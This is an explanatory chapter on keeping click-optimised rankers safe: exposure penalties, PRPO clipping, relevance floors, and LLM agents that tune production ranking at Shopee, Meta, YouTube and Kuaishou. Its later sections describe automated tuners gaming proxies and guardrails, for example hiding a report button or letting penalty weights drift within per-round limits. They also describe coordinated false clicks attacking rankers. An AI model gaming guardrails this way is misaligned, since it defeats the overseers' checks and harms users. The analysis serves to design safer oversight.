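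In the kettle example, whether clicks are hackable depends on which rankings are allowed. If page C, the clickbait, has to stay last, the ranker can choose only between A, B, C (0.70 clicks, DCG 2.63) and B, A, C (0.65 clicks, DCG 2.26). The first order is better on both measures. Allowing A, C, B as well makes clicks hackable, because that order gets more clicks than A, B, C (0.775) but has a lower DCG (2.50). The safe restriction required knowing that page C was bad, and a company doesn't know this about most pages.

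### Restrictions that need no new training method

A simple restriction is to let the new model reorder only the top $k$ results of the old ranker. A useless page below the cutoff then can't reach the top, however many clicks the model predicts for it. But clickbait already in the top $k$ can still rise to first place, and a good page just below the cutoff can't rise at all.

Another restriction is to swap only neighbouring items. BubbleRank, an online learning method, starts from the production ranking and tries such swaps on live users. It makes a swap permanent once the clicks give enough confidence that the lower item is more attractive. For the kettle pages, the most harmful single swap that gains clicks moves page C from third to second place, which cuts DCG by 5 percent. Putting page C first would cut it by a third. A second swap could still put page C first, so this limit controls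 the size of each step more than the total distance the ranking moves.

A company can also keep the old ranker until it has strong evidence that the new one is better. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) describes one such method, the safe exploration algorithm of Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke. The algorithm uses high-confidence bounds on performance to choose between the ranker that collected the data and a newly trained one.

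Suppose the old ranking gets 0.70 clicks per search and the estimate for a new one is 0.775, with a margin of error of 0.10. The lower limit is 0.675, so a cautious company keeps the old ranking. With four times the data, the margin shrinks to 0.05 and the lower limit rises to 0.725, so the company switches. Requiring the lower limit to be above 0.70 protects users from a ranking that seemed better only by chance. It doesn't protect them from page C, because the order A, C, B really does get 0.775 clicks per search.

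The safe exploration algorithm chooses between finished rankers. If the new one fails the test, the company gains nothing, even if half of its changes were good. A training method with a built-in limit can keep the changes that have strong support and leave the rest of the ranking unchanged.

### Why limits on whole lists fail

Reinforcement learning methods usually limit how much the probability of each action may change. This doesn't work when a ranker's action is the whole list it shows, because there are far too many possible lists. Twenty candidates can fill five places in 1,860,480 different orders, and the old policy has probably never shown most of them. Inverse propensity scoring on whole lists divides by the probability that the old policy would show exactly that list, so the few logged lists that match the new policy's get enormous weights.

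A limit on list probabilities also ignores how similar two lists are, so swapping the last two items counts as much as reversing the whole page. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a log of a single click. Without a limit, training puts the clicked item first. With a limit on list probabilities, the trained policy shows the old list 90 percent of the time and the list with the clicked item on top the other 10 percent. With a limit on exposure, the policy shows one list with the clicked item slightly higher than before, which is a more sensible response to one click.

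Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, point out another problem with treating the list as one action. If the first item is very relevant, training also rewards every item below it, even though those items contributed nothing. They address both this problem and the large random errors of standard methods by estimating how the training objective changes with each item's exposure. They designed the method to make training faster and more stable rather than safer, but it works with any smooth function of exposure, including measures of how far two policies differ, so it should make exposure limits easier to implement.

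To measure distance by exposure, Gupta and colleagues first turn exposure into shares. Let $\rho(d)$ be the probability that a user examines item $d$ under the new policy, and $\rho_0(d)$ the same probability under the old one. Dividing each by $Z$, the sum of the examination probabilities over all places, gives shares $\rho'(d)$ and $\rho_0'(d)$ that add up to one. For one query, the divergence between the policies is

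$$d_2=\sum_d \rho_0'(d)\left(\frac{\rho'(d)}{\rho_0'(d)}\right)^2$$

and the full measure averages this over queries. It is 1 if both policies give every item the same exposure, and it grows quickly if the new policy gives a lot of exposure to items that used to get little.

In the kettle example, users examine the three places with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so $Z$ is 1.75. If the old order is A, B, C, moving page C up one place gives a divergence of about 1.21, and moving it to the top gives 2.5. Both divergences would be infinite if they were computed from list probabilities, because the old ranker never showed either new list.

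### A penalty for changing exposure

The safe objective of Gupta and colleagues subtracts a penalty from the estimated number of clicks:

$$\hat U(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\,Z\,d_2}{\delta\,N}}$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest value. The terms are:

- $\hat U(\pi)$, the IPS estimate of how many clicks per search the new policy would get.
- $Z$, the total attention that a ranking receives. More attention brings more clicks per search, which increases the possible error in the estimate.
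- $N$, the number of logged searches. The penalty shrinks with the square root of $N$, so four times the data halves it.
- $\delta$, the permitted chance that the policy's true performance is below the value of the objective. A smaller $\delta$ means a larger penalty.
- $d_2$, the divergence in exposure between the new and the old policy.

If users follow the position-based model, a policy chosen in advance gets at least as many clicks as the objective's value with probability $1-\delta$. The proof uses the divergence to bound the variance of the IPS estimate, then applies Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often an estimate can exceed its average by a given amount.

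The table gives the objective's value for three orders of the kettle pages, with $\delta=0.05$ and the simplifying assumption that the click estimates are exactly right:

| Order | Clicks | Divergence | Value, 50 searches | Value, 100 searches | Value, 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.700 | 1.00 | −0.115 | 0.123 | 0.518 |
| A, C, B | 0.775 | 1.21 | −0.124 | 0.140 | 0.574 |
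| C, A, B | 0.875 | 2.50 | −0.414 | −0.037 | 0.587 |

With 50 searches, the old order has the highest value. With 100, the highest value comes from moving page C up one place, and with 1,000, from putting page C first. The other three orders never have the highest value. The penalty is meant to prevent errors caused by too little data, and it does. Page C's appeal isn't caused by too little data, so collecting more data removes the protection against it.

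The guarantee is also weaker than the word "safe" suggests. With 1,000 searches, the order C, A, B is guaranteed at least 0.587 clicks with 95 percent probability, but the old order gets 0.70, so the guarantee doesn't establish that the new order is better, even on clicks. Cantelli's inequality also applies to a single policy chosen in advance. Training picks the policy that looks best out of many, which raises the probability of an overestimate above $\delta$.

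The experiments are more encouraging than these objections. Gupta and colleagues simulated clicks on three public datasets with expert grades, Yahoo! Webscope, MSLR-WEB30k and Istella. They trained the old ranker on 3 percent of the grades and displayed five results per search. The clicks were noisy, since users who examined a result clicked it with probability 0.2 if it had the lowest grade and only 0.3 if it had the highest. These are the NDCG scores over the first five places:

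| Method | Searches | Yahoo! | MSLR | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranker | – | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.635 |
| Whole-list IPS | 400 | 0.656 | 0.359 | 0.578 |
| Whole-list IPS with penalty | 400 | 0.617 | 0.359 | 0.449 |
| Exposure-based IPS | 400 | 0.659 | 0.389 | 0.576 |
| Exposure-based IPS with penalty | 400 | 0.677 | 0.434 | 0.635 |
| Exposure-based IPS | 1 billion | 0.730 | 0.481 | 0.706 |
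| Exposure-based IPS with penalty | 1 billion | 0.730 | 0.480 | 0.706 |

After training on 400 searches, plain IPS made the ranking worse on all three datasets, while the exposure penalty kept it at about the old ranker's level. Depending on the dataset, training took about 125 to 400 searches to match the old ranker with the penalty, compared with about 1,100 to 11,000 without it. With a billion searches, the penalty made no significant difference.

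The whole-list penalty hurt performance on two datasets, most of all Istella. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the training method having to estimate the old policy from the log, which meant the penalty pushed the new ranker towards the exact lists that happened to be logged.

In practice, $\delta$ is better understood as a setting to tune than as a level of confidence. With $\delta=0.1$, which should mean 90 percent confidence, the ranker behaved almost exactly like one without the penalty, including its poor early results. Values as low as 0.00001 worked well and had no visible drawback in these experiments.

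In 2024, Gupta and colleagues extended the method to trust bias and the doubly robust estimator. The new penalty contains the extra factor

$$\sqrt2\left(1+\max_k\frac{\beta_k}{\alpha_k}\right)$$

where $\beta_k$ is the probability of a click on an irrelevant item in place $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is the effect of relevance. With the trust-bias values given earlier, the factor is about 4, so other things being equal the penalty takes about 16 times as many searches to shrink to a given size. In the main experiment $\delta$ was 0.95, which by the theorem means that the bound holds with a probability of at least 5 percent. The ranker still avoided the doubly robust estimator's early losses, but a 5 percent guarantee can't be the reason.

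### Proximal ranking policy optimisation

Gupta and colleagues also proposed proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), a limit that does not rely on a model of user behaviour. PRPO stops rewarding a change once an item's weight in the ranking metric has moved by a set proportion from its weight under the old ranker.

Let $\omega_0(d)$ be the metric weight of item $d$ under the old ranker and $\omega(d)$ its weight under the new one. With DCG, an item that is always in place $k$ has a weight of $1/\log_2(k+1)$. Let $r(d)$ be the item's estimated relevance multiplied by its old weight. PRPO maximises the sum of $f(\omega(d)/\omega_0(d),\,r(d))$ over all items and queries, where

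$$f(x,r)=\begin{cases}\min(x,\epsilon_+)\,r & \text{if } r\ge 0\\ \max(x,\epsilon_-)\,r & \text{if } r<0\end{cases}$$

Without the limits $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$, the old weight would cancel out and leave the ordinary estimate of DCG. The limits cap what an item can earn by moving. With an upper limit of 1.15, this is what an item with positive estimated relevance can earn if the old ranker had it in sixth place:

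| New place | DCG weight | Ratio to old weight | Ratio after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.356 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.81 | 1.15 |

Moving the item up to fourth place raises the objective, but moving it higher does not raise it further. Relevance estimates can also be negative, as in the correction for trust bias. If the lower limit is 1/1.15, or about 0.87, moving an item with a negative estimate from fourth place to below sixth raises the objective no more than moving it to sixth.

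For the kettle pages, suppose the relevance estimates are the true click probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C, so the estimates overrate page C. If the old order is A, B, C, the objective has these values:

| Order | Without clipping | Clipped at 1.15 | DCG from judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.889 | 0.889 | 2.63 |
| A, C, B | 0.929 | 0.895 | 2.50 |
| C, A, B | 1.002 | 0.747 | 1.76 |

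With clipping, page C, the clickbait, moves up one place and stays there instead of reaching the top, because its gain is capped while page A's loss from dropping to second counts in full. A limit below about 1.13 would have kept the old order, and one above about 1.75 would have let page C take first place. Unlike the penalty in the previous method, a fixed limit has the same effect however many searches there are.

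The limit caps the reward for moving an item, so the item's weight can still change by more than the limit. Page C's weight rose by 26 percent, despite a 15 percent limit, because it moved from third to second and there is no place in between. Moving from second to first raises an item's DCG weight even more, by 58 percent. An item can also exceed its limit when the items above it move down.

GRPO, the method for generative recommenders, also clips, but it compares the policy with a slightly older copy of itself, so many small updates can add up to a large change. PRPO compares every candidate ranking with the same trusted ranker throughout training. It multiplies each item's usual training gradient by one or zero, so engineers can add it to most existing ranking methods.

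Gupta and colleagues call PRPO unconditionally safe. They prove that for any permitted change in performance, however small, some pair of limits keeps the actual change within it. The proof sets both limits to 1, which is meant to make the old ranking the best solution. It therefore shows that keeping the old ranking avoids all harm, but not how much harm a limit of 1.15 allows.

Even the proof for limits of 1 has a small gap. If an item with a negative estimate is ranked just above one with a positive estimate, swapping them leaves the objective unchanged, so the old ranking is one of several best solutions. Breaking ties in favor of the old order would fix this.

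### Clicks that are meant to mislead

The strongest reason to use a limit that doesn't depend on user behaviour is that some people click to manipulate the ranking. A seller might hire people or run software to click on a product, and a group of fans might do the same for a song. These clicks aren't evidence of what other users want. The clickers also don't choose items in the way that the corrections for position and trust bias assume.

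Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, studied attackers who coordinate false feedback without seeing how anyone else responds. The attacks targeted algorithms that update the ranking after every user. In simulations with film ratings from MovieLens, the system chose three films out of ten in each of 500,000 rounds. False feedback in less than 3 percent of the rounds made the attackers' chosen films the most recommended. Honest feedback in the remaining rounds didn't correct this, because better films were no longer on the list and couldn't get clicks, as happened unintentionally to the better kettle guide.

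Chattopadhyay and colleagues also prove that, for two common algorithms, the amount of false feedback needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a system that runs for longer is not proportionally harder to attack. However, the experiments used a tiny catalogue, gave the simulated attackers full control of the feedback in the rounds they manipulated, and included no attempt to detect them. The results show that these algorithms are fragile, but do not measure how often click fraud succeeds against commercial rankers, which may filter out suspicious traffic. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that ordinary users could also coordinate false feedback to promote socially useful items that attract few clicks.

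Gupta and colleagues tested their methods on an extreme form of misleading feedback by inverting every click probability. With their trust-bias values, a simulated user clicked a fully relevant item in fifth place 40 percent of the time and an irrelevant one 92 percent of the time. In first place, the figures were 0 and 35 percent. The estimators processed these clicks as if they came from normal users, so their relevance estimates were backwards.

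With fixed limits, PRPO's largest drops in performance were about 12 percent on Yahoo!, 10 percent on MSLR and 20 percent on Istella. These figures cover several settings, the loosest of which let an item's weight range from a quarter to four times its old value. With both limits set to 1, performance never fell below the old ranker's after about 400 searches. The doubly robust method with the exposure penalty got much worse as the data grew, even with a large penalty. The penalty shrinks as $N$ rises, so the inverted clicks eventually determined the ranking.

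This is good evidence that a fixed limit contains the damage when the estimates are badly wrong. It is less direct evidence about fraud, because real attackers usually promote particular items and leave most clicks alone. Under a limit of 1.15, false clicks could still lift a product from sixth place to fourth, which may be all a seller wants. The attack could also continue in the next round of training if the company uses the manipulated ranking as its new reference.

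### What the limit costs

A limit that doesn't depend on user behaviour restricts good changes as much as bad ones. Suppose the old ranker has put an excellent page in thirtieth place. With a limit of 1.15, moving the page above eighteenth place brings no further reward, however strong the evidence that people want it.

The limit holds back items that the old ranker rarely showed even more. If the old ranker put page D, the good page that had no clicks, in third place in one search out of 20, page D's old DCG weight was 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. Under the limit, the new ranker earns credit for raising that weight only to about 0.029, while an item in first place has a weight of 1. Training therefore gives almost no reward for showing page D more often. A company that uses a tight limit needs a separate way to find neglected pages, such as the small share of random displays described earlier.

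Every method in this section also takes the old ranker as its standard. Gupta defines a new policy as unsafe if it performs worse than the current production policy, so a ranker that shows as much clickbait as its predecessor counts as safe. This standard was reasonable in the simulations, because the old ranker had learned from expert grades. A production ranker that has learned from clicks for years may be a poor standard. A company could instead use an older version, or one trained on expert grades, if its results are still good enough to show to users.

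Gupta and colleagues reduce this drawback by loosening PRPO's limits as data accumulate. In their main experiment, the lower limit was $100/N$ and the upper limit $N/100$, where $N$ is the number of searches. Both limits are 1 with 100 searches, but they are 0.5 and 2 with 200, and 0.01 and 100 with 10,000. In the simulation, first place had only about 1.67 times the weight of fifth, so an upper limit of 2 no longer affected promotions among items that the old ranker always showed. It still held back items that the old ranker had rarely shown, whose relevance estimates were least reliable.

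With these loosening limits and normal clicks, PRPO caught up with the old ranker within about 500 searches on all three datasets and eventually performed as well as the doubly robust estimator. But the test with inverted clicks used fixed limits, so the two results come from different versions of the method, and neither version achieved both. Loosening limits eventually stop restricting the doubly robust objective, so enough inverted clicks would make PRPO's ranking worse too. The tests with normal clicks included only one fixed setting, which kept the ranking close to the old one, so they don't show how much improvement a moderate fixed limit would prevent.

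The number of searches is a sensible basis for loosening the limits if the main danger is random error. But having more searches doesn't show that the clicks measure relevance or come from real users. If the clicks on page C are misleading, a million of them are no better a reason to put it first than a thousand. A company that suspects clicks are a poor proxy for relevance should keep the limits fixed as clicks accumulate, and loosen them only when other evidence, such as expert grades or users' survey answers, supports the changes that the limits are blocking.

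## Constraining the objective and bounding automatic tuning

A limit on how far a ranking may move protects users only indirectly, because it doesn't depend on whether the results are good. A company that can measure relevance or satisfaction, even roughly, can add that measure to the objective as a second goal or require it to stay above a minimum.

### A price or a floor

Let $C(\pi)$ be the clicks per search under policy $\pi$, and $R(\pi)$ its relevance, such as its average NDCG on graded queries. Adding relevance as a second goal means maximising $C(\pi)+wR(\pi)$ for some fixed weight $w$. Requiring a minimum $c$ means solving

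$$\max_\pi\; C(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\pi)\ge c$$

If relevance is only a weighted term in the objective, training can reduce it by any amount as long as clicks rise enough to compensate. A floor prevents this by setting a minimum level of relevance that the ranker must keep, even if it gets fewer clicks.

The two can choose differently among the same four rankings (the numbers are invented):

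| Ranking | Clicks per search | NDCG | Score with $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

A weight of 1 selects ranking 3. Only rankings 1 and 2 meet a floor of 0.90, so that floor selects ranking 2, which gets more clicks. No weight selects ranking 2. Weights below about 0.42 select ranking 4, weights from about 0.42 to 1.25 select ranking 3, and higher weights select ranking 1.

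Now suppose publishers learn to write more enticing headlines, and ranking 4 rises to 1.10 clicks per search. Its score with a weight of 1 becomes 1.70, so the ranker switches to it and NDCG drops from 0.84 to 0.60. With the floor, the ranker still selects ranking 2. Similarly, enough predicted replies can outweigh X's weight of −234 on predicted reports.

A weakness of a floor is that it doesn't reward relevance above the minimum. If a fifth ranking had a perfect NDCG and 0.655 clicks, the constrained ranker would still choose ranking 2 because it gets 0.005 more clicks. The weighted score would choose the fifth ranking. A company can use both, with a weight to reward relevance and a floor to limit how much relevance the ranker gives up for clicks.

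The standard way to solve the constrained problem uses its Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=C(\pi)+\lambda\,(R(\pi)-c),\qquad \lambda\ge0$$

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier $\lambda$ and updating the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(c-R(\pi))\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. While $\lambda$ stays fixed, this is the weighted score with $w=\lambda$. The update then raises the price of lost relevance when relevance is below the floor and lowers it when relevance is above.

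In the example, when the multiplier is just under 1.25, training selects ranking 3, which is below the floor, so the multiplier rises. Once it is just over 1.25, training selects ranking 1 and the multiplier falls. Training keeps alternating between rankings 3 and 1 and never settles on ranking 2. If the policy is allowed to choose at random, the best solution shows ranking 3 in 62.5 percent of searches and ranking 1 in the rest. This gets 0.725 clicks with an average NDCG of exactly 0.90, but most searches get a page below the floor.

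### Watch time with constraints at Kuaishou

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to Kuaishou's feed. The recommender should maximise total watch time over a session while keeping likes, follows, shares and other responses above set minimums. Each response has its own multiplier, and trying ten values for each of five multipliers would take 100,000 training runs. A single model that predicts the sum also mostly learns about watch time, because every video produces some watch time but a user may go through dozens of videos without pressing "like".

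Their method therefore trains a separate value model for each response and works in two stages. It first trains one policy for each secondary response, such as a policy that only seeks likes. It then trains the main policy to increase watch time while staying close to all of these. The ideal main policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{A_1}{\sum_j\lambda_j}\right)\prod_i \pi_i(a\mid s)^{\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

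Here $\pi_i$ is the policy trained for response $i$, $A_1$ is how much more watch time video $a$ is expected to bring than average in situation $s$, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly $\pi_i$ influences the result. Suppose the only such policy is for likes, and it shows a recipe 60 percent of the time and a cliffhanger 40 percent. If the cliffhanger's watch-time advantage is 1 higher than the recipe's, the main policy shows the cliffhanger 64 percent of the time with $\lambda=1$ and 46 percent with $\lambda=4$.

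Kuaishou launched the method in full after live tests in which, according to Cai and colleagues, it beat other methods on both watch time and interactions. But the launched version limits the distance from other policies instead of checking the minimums in the original problem, and it gives every $\lambda_i$ the same preset value. The multipliers therefore act as fixed weights, and none rises when likes fall too low. Likes and follows are also proxies. The method can stop watch time from crowding them out, but it doesn't measure whether people were glad they watched.

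### A budget that code can enforce

A constraint is most dependable when a program can check it before users see anything. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Meta, where a language model divides a fixed retrieval budget among the sources that supply candidates to a video service. Every three days, the model reviews each source's performance and the effects of its own recent changes, then proposes a new multiplier for each source within a set range. If the total exceeds the budget, an optimiser replaces the proposal with the nearest one that fits. For example, with a budget of 100, proposals of 60, 50 and 20 become 50, 40 and 10.

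The first round produced a small gain in watch time and no significant change in viewing sessions. In the second, the model moved the budget too aggressively and the gain disappeared. After several more cycles, an A/B test on millions of users showed 0.16 percent more sessions and 0.15 percent more watch time at no extra serving cost. A version with separate allocations for different groups raised sessions by 0.23 percent among new users with little history.

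A second service solved the reverse problem, minimising cost while holding engagement at a target. The first round saved millions of dollars a year, and the second round increased those savings by 44 percent with no statistically significant change in engagement. Here the constraint is on engagement, which the company can measure only after serving the change, and only with some error. A floor on relevance or satisfaction has the same measurement problem.

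### A language model that tunes a ranking formula

*Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Sortify, a system at the Southeast Asian online marketplace Shopee. Shopee ranks products with a formula that combines expected orders, sales value, advertising and price, and Sortify tunes seven of the formula's parameters on live traffic.

People choose the goal and the constraints when they set the system up for a market. The goal is to increase the "influence share" of sales value, which is the portion of the difference between products' scores that comes from sales value. If two products differ by 3 points because of sales value, 1 because of orders and 1 because of advertising, the share for that pair is 60 percent. The full measure averages over pairs and gives more weight to those near the top. It is calculated from the scoring formula, not from what shoppers buy,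 so it can rise without anyone buying more.

Each round takes about four hours:

1. Sortify collects 3.5 hours of A/B results and stores them with the offline figures for the same settings.
2. For each of six pairs of measures, a regression updates a line that converts an offline change into an expected online change.
3. A language model receives the slopes and intercepts of these lines, the last 20 rounds, the last 30 updates to the lines and the current penalty weights. It may propose changes to the intercepts and multipliers for the penalty weights, and it must cite past rounds as evidence. It may also propose nothing.
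4. Code cuts each intercept change to within ±0.1 and each multiplier to between 0.5 and 2, and keeps the weights within a range such as 1,000 to 80,000. An unusable reply changes nothing.
5. The system uses the lines to work out how far each guarded measure may fall offline. It also raises the penalty weight by 28 percent for each constraint that the last round broke, and lowers the others by 8 percent.
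6. A search program tries 5,000 settings of the seven parameters and publishes the best one to the test group.

The language model thus never sets the ranking parameters directly. The search program does, by maximising

$$10\,u-\sum_j\lambda_j v_j^2$$

where $u$ is the relative gain in influence share, $v_j$ is the amount by which a setting breaks constraint $j$ (zero if it doesn't), and $\lambda_j$ is the penalty weight. Squaring makes large breaches disproportionately expensive, but they still have a price. A 5 percent gain in influence share is worth 0.5 points. With a weight of 80,000, that pays for a breach of 0.25 percent, and with a weight of 1,000, for one of 2.2 percent.

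### Why a limit on each round is not enough

If the language model doubled a penalty weight every round, the weight would go from 1,000 to 80,000 in seven rounds, or about 28 hours. Halving it every round would cross the range just as quickly and be more dangerous. The weights start between 15,000 and 30,000, so they would reach the bottom in four or five halvings. The automatic increase for broken constraints would only slow the fall. Even if the constraint were broken every round, the weight would still fall by 36 percent a round and go from 80,000 to 1,000 in ten rounds.

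The outer range protects users more than the limit on each step does, but it is wide, since the penalty for the same breach is 80 times as large at the top as at the bottom. For the intercepts, Cheng and colleagues describe only the limit per round. The regression removes about a fifth of an intercept's error each round, so a model that added 0.1 every round would eventually make the intercept about 0.5 too high. Sortify's prediction of the guarded measure's online performance would then be 50 percentage points too high, and the constraint would have almost no effect.

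No such drift occurred in the reported trial. Over seven rounds, the number of changes the language model proposed fell from five to two, and the last ones were as small as 0.005. But the trial lasted only 25 hours, and the code would have permitted the drift.

A fixed reference, like the one in PRPO, would prevent this. If engineers have approved a penalty weight of 20,000, the code can keep it between 10,000 and 40,000 no matter how many tuning rounds pass, and require a person's approval to go outside that range.

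Limits on settings may also fail to limit the rankings users get. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a platform where a separate rate-limiting system changed the weights at serving time, leaving one item with an effective weight 1/67 of its configured weight. Limits should therefore apply to the effective weights or to the rankings.

Guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen, can drift in the same way. Suppose each of 20 successive changes reduces satisfaction by 0.05 percent, too little for its A/B test to detect. Every change passes, and satisfaction ends up about 1 percent lower. Comparing the current ranker with a much older version, kept running for a small group of users, would make the total loss easier to see.

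### What Sortify's constraints missed

These are the changes relative to the control group in the seven-round trial, which has no results for the first round:

| Round | Sales value | Orders | Ad revenue | Advertiser value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.6% | 0.0% | +0.7% | +7.9% |
| 3 | −1.5% | +1.7% | −0.8% | −1.0% |
| 4 | +0.2% | +1.7% | −8.7% | −8.1% |
| 5 | +1.9% | +3.8% | −5.8% | −5.6% |
| 6 | +0.9% | +2.7% | −9.4% | −10.8% |
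| 7 | +9.2% | +12.5% | +5.7% | −8.9% |

Advertiser value, a measure of advertisers' return on their spending, fell in each of the last five rounds. Cheng and colleagues list no constraint on it. They did constrain the influence of the advertising term and the share of ads in the top ten places, yet ad revenue fell in four of the six rounds. The individual figures are uncertain, and the impressive last round covers only about 12,000 impressions in the early morning. But five consecutive declines in advertiser value are hard to dismiss as noise, and Cheng and colleagues also treat them as a real limitation.

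The parameter for advertising orders moved between 1.96 and 8.91 during the trial. A high value improved the goal but hurt unpaid results, so the tightened constraints lowered it in the next round. The Lagrangian example alternates between rankings 1 and 3 in a similar way.

In a second country, people made the most important decisions. Sales value averaged 2.4 percent below the control group's over the first 11 rounds. Engineers then narrowed the search, but sales value and ad revenue both rose in only one of the next 12 rounds. They froze that round's settings and tested them on new data for a week, in case the gains had been luck. Sales value per user rose by 4.15 percent and ad revenue by 3.58 percent, so Shopee released the settings to everyone.

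Orders per user rose by only 0.17 percent, while the value of each order rose by 3.97 percent. Shoppers may have found better products, or the ranker may have shown them more expensive ones. Returns or a survey could help distinguish these explanations, but the reported measures include neither.

### YouTube's agents and A/B Agent

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at YouTube that have much more freedom. Google's Gemini models write changes to the training algorithm, the neural network's structure and even the reward that the recommender learns from. One agent proposes changes and scores them offline. Another ranks the candidates once a day, tests the most promising ones on live traffic and ends weak experiments.

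The offline score for a new training algorithm or network is its error in predicting fixed labels. A new reward changes the labels, so the errors are no longer comparable. For instance, a reward based only on clicks is easier to predict than one that also includes satisfaction, so it would look better on this score. The agents instead judge a new reward by other measures, such as how well the model's predictions correlate with long watches. These measures are also proxies, so the live test remains the main protection.

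The best-documented new reward added a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with the site. It raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05 percent and a metric for the part of the site where it was used by 0.17 percent, both statistically significant. On average, the agents' changes did better on the YouTube-wide metric than 64 percent of the manual launches of the previous six months. Wang and colleagues do not name the metrics, so outsiders can't judge how closely they reflect user value. The guardrails they show are instructions in the second agent's prompt, for example to keep a metric from rising by more than 1 percent. These instructions make compliance likely but don't guarantee it, as Sortify's code does for the limits on its proposals.

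At Kuaishou, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, use a language model to design and refine ranking strategies for shopping in short videos. The system compares strategies by

$$U=\sum_{j}w_j\,\rho_j\Delta_j-\lambda\sum_{k}w_k\max(0,-\rho_k\Delta_k)$$

The first sum covers the main metrics and the second the guardrails. Each $\Delta$ is a measured change, $w$ its importance and $\rho$ a number from 0 to 1 for the confidence in the measurement. Three of the five strategies it tested had these results, in percent:

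| Strategy | Sales value | Clicks | Watch time | Live sales | Platform sales | Platform orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.566 | +1.235 | −0.033 | −1.136 | −0.115 | −0.086 |
| 3 | +2.902 | +0.460 | +0.085 | −0.108 | +0.639 | +0.176 |
| 5 | +4.829 | +0.370 | +0.078 | +0.812 | +0.188 | +0.288 |

The last four columns are guardrails. Strategy 2 got the most clicks of the five and did worse than the control group on every guardrail. If sales value is the only main metric and every weight, including $\lambda$, is 1, strategy 2's guardrail losses add up to 1.37 and its utility is still about 1.2. The formula would therefore rank it above making no change, whereas a rule that no guardrail may fall would reject it. The same rule would reject strategy 3 for a 0.108 percent fall that could easily be chance.

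For all three strategies, the confidence interval of every guardrail change includes zero. The test therefore doesn't establish that strategy 2 did harm, or that strategy 5 did none. Live sales under strategy 5, for example, could plausibly have fallen by 0.43 percent. The confidence factor makes this problem worse, because a loss on a guardrail that is noisier than the main metric counts for less than an equally large gain in sales. A cautious formula would instead use the lower end of the guardrail's interval.

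The four systems also differ in when people are involved:

| System | What the agent may change | What guards the change | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sortify | Intercepts and penalty weights, which steer a search over seven parameters | Limits in code, penalties on lost order and ad influence | Goal and constraints at the start, long test and full release at the end |
| YouTube's agents | Training algorithm, network and reward | Offline scores, live tests, guardrails in the prompt | Research idea at the start, review of live results |
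| CORAL | Budget for each source, or service level for each user group | Bounded choices, a cost budget in code or an engagement target | Supervision while changes go live automatically |
| A/B Agent | Ranking strategies and their parameters | Rule checks, model judges, penalties on guardrail losses | Review for system-level risks before launch |

A/B Agent's reviewers can block a risky strategy, but they don't alter strategies or judge their benefits. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent works alone until it has a finished candidate, and engineers then decide which candidates enter an A/B test. This is slower, but no user sees an agent's change before a person has approved it.

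### What the optimiser does inside the limits

Limits reduce harm. In the example with four rankings, a ranker that starts from ranking 1 and is optimized only for clicks would move to ranking 4 and lose 0.40 of NDCG. With the floor, it moves to ranking 2 and loses 0.08. The optimization still lowers relevance to gain clicks, and it will lower NDCG as far as the floor allows whenever that brings more clicks. The floor also limits only the loss in NDCG, so users can lose much more if they care about something that the judges' grades miss.

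A proxy can mislead an automatic tuner even when the tuner breaks no rules. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes an agent that tuned search suggestions at Meta, whose first version aimed to predict clicks more accurately. This mostly rewarded it for direct-navigation results, where clicks are trivial to predict, and its offline gains did not reliably carry over to users. Engineers noticed the problem, which the agent could not have found by following its own score, and changed the objective to 30 percent click prediction and 70 percent prediction of what users did afterwards.

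In an A/B test, the model produced with the revised objective increased the number of searches by 0.23 percent, with a margin of error of 0.15. It also made results slower to appear, and although latency was a guardrail, the team accepted the delay in return for the gain. A guardrail that managers can waive is also a trade-off, made at launch instead of in the formula. The gain is ambiguous because people also search more when their first search fails, although the later actions that the team tracked moved in a favourable direction.

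An optimiser can also satisfy a guardrail in ways its designers did not intend. Suppose the guardrail requires an average NDCG of at least 0.90, and nine in ten searches are common ones that average 0.95. The average for rare searches can then fall to 0.45 without breaching the floor. Separate floors for common and rare searches would prevent this, though each needs enough graded queries to be reliable. If a tuner may change the layout as well as the order, it can also keep user reports below a limit by making the report button harder to find.

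The guardrails that Shopee, Meta and Kuaishou name in these systems measure sales, engagement, advertising, speed or cost. Companies already log these measures, so they are cheap to monitor, but a ranker that promotes page C, the clickbait, could pass most of them. Expert grades and survey answers take longer to collect and cost more. A tuner that runs a new round every four hours will usually finish many rounds before those results arrive, so a company that relies on them has to slow the tuner down or limit how much it can change the ranker between checks.

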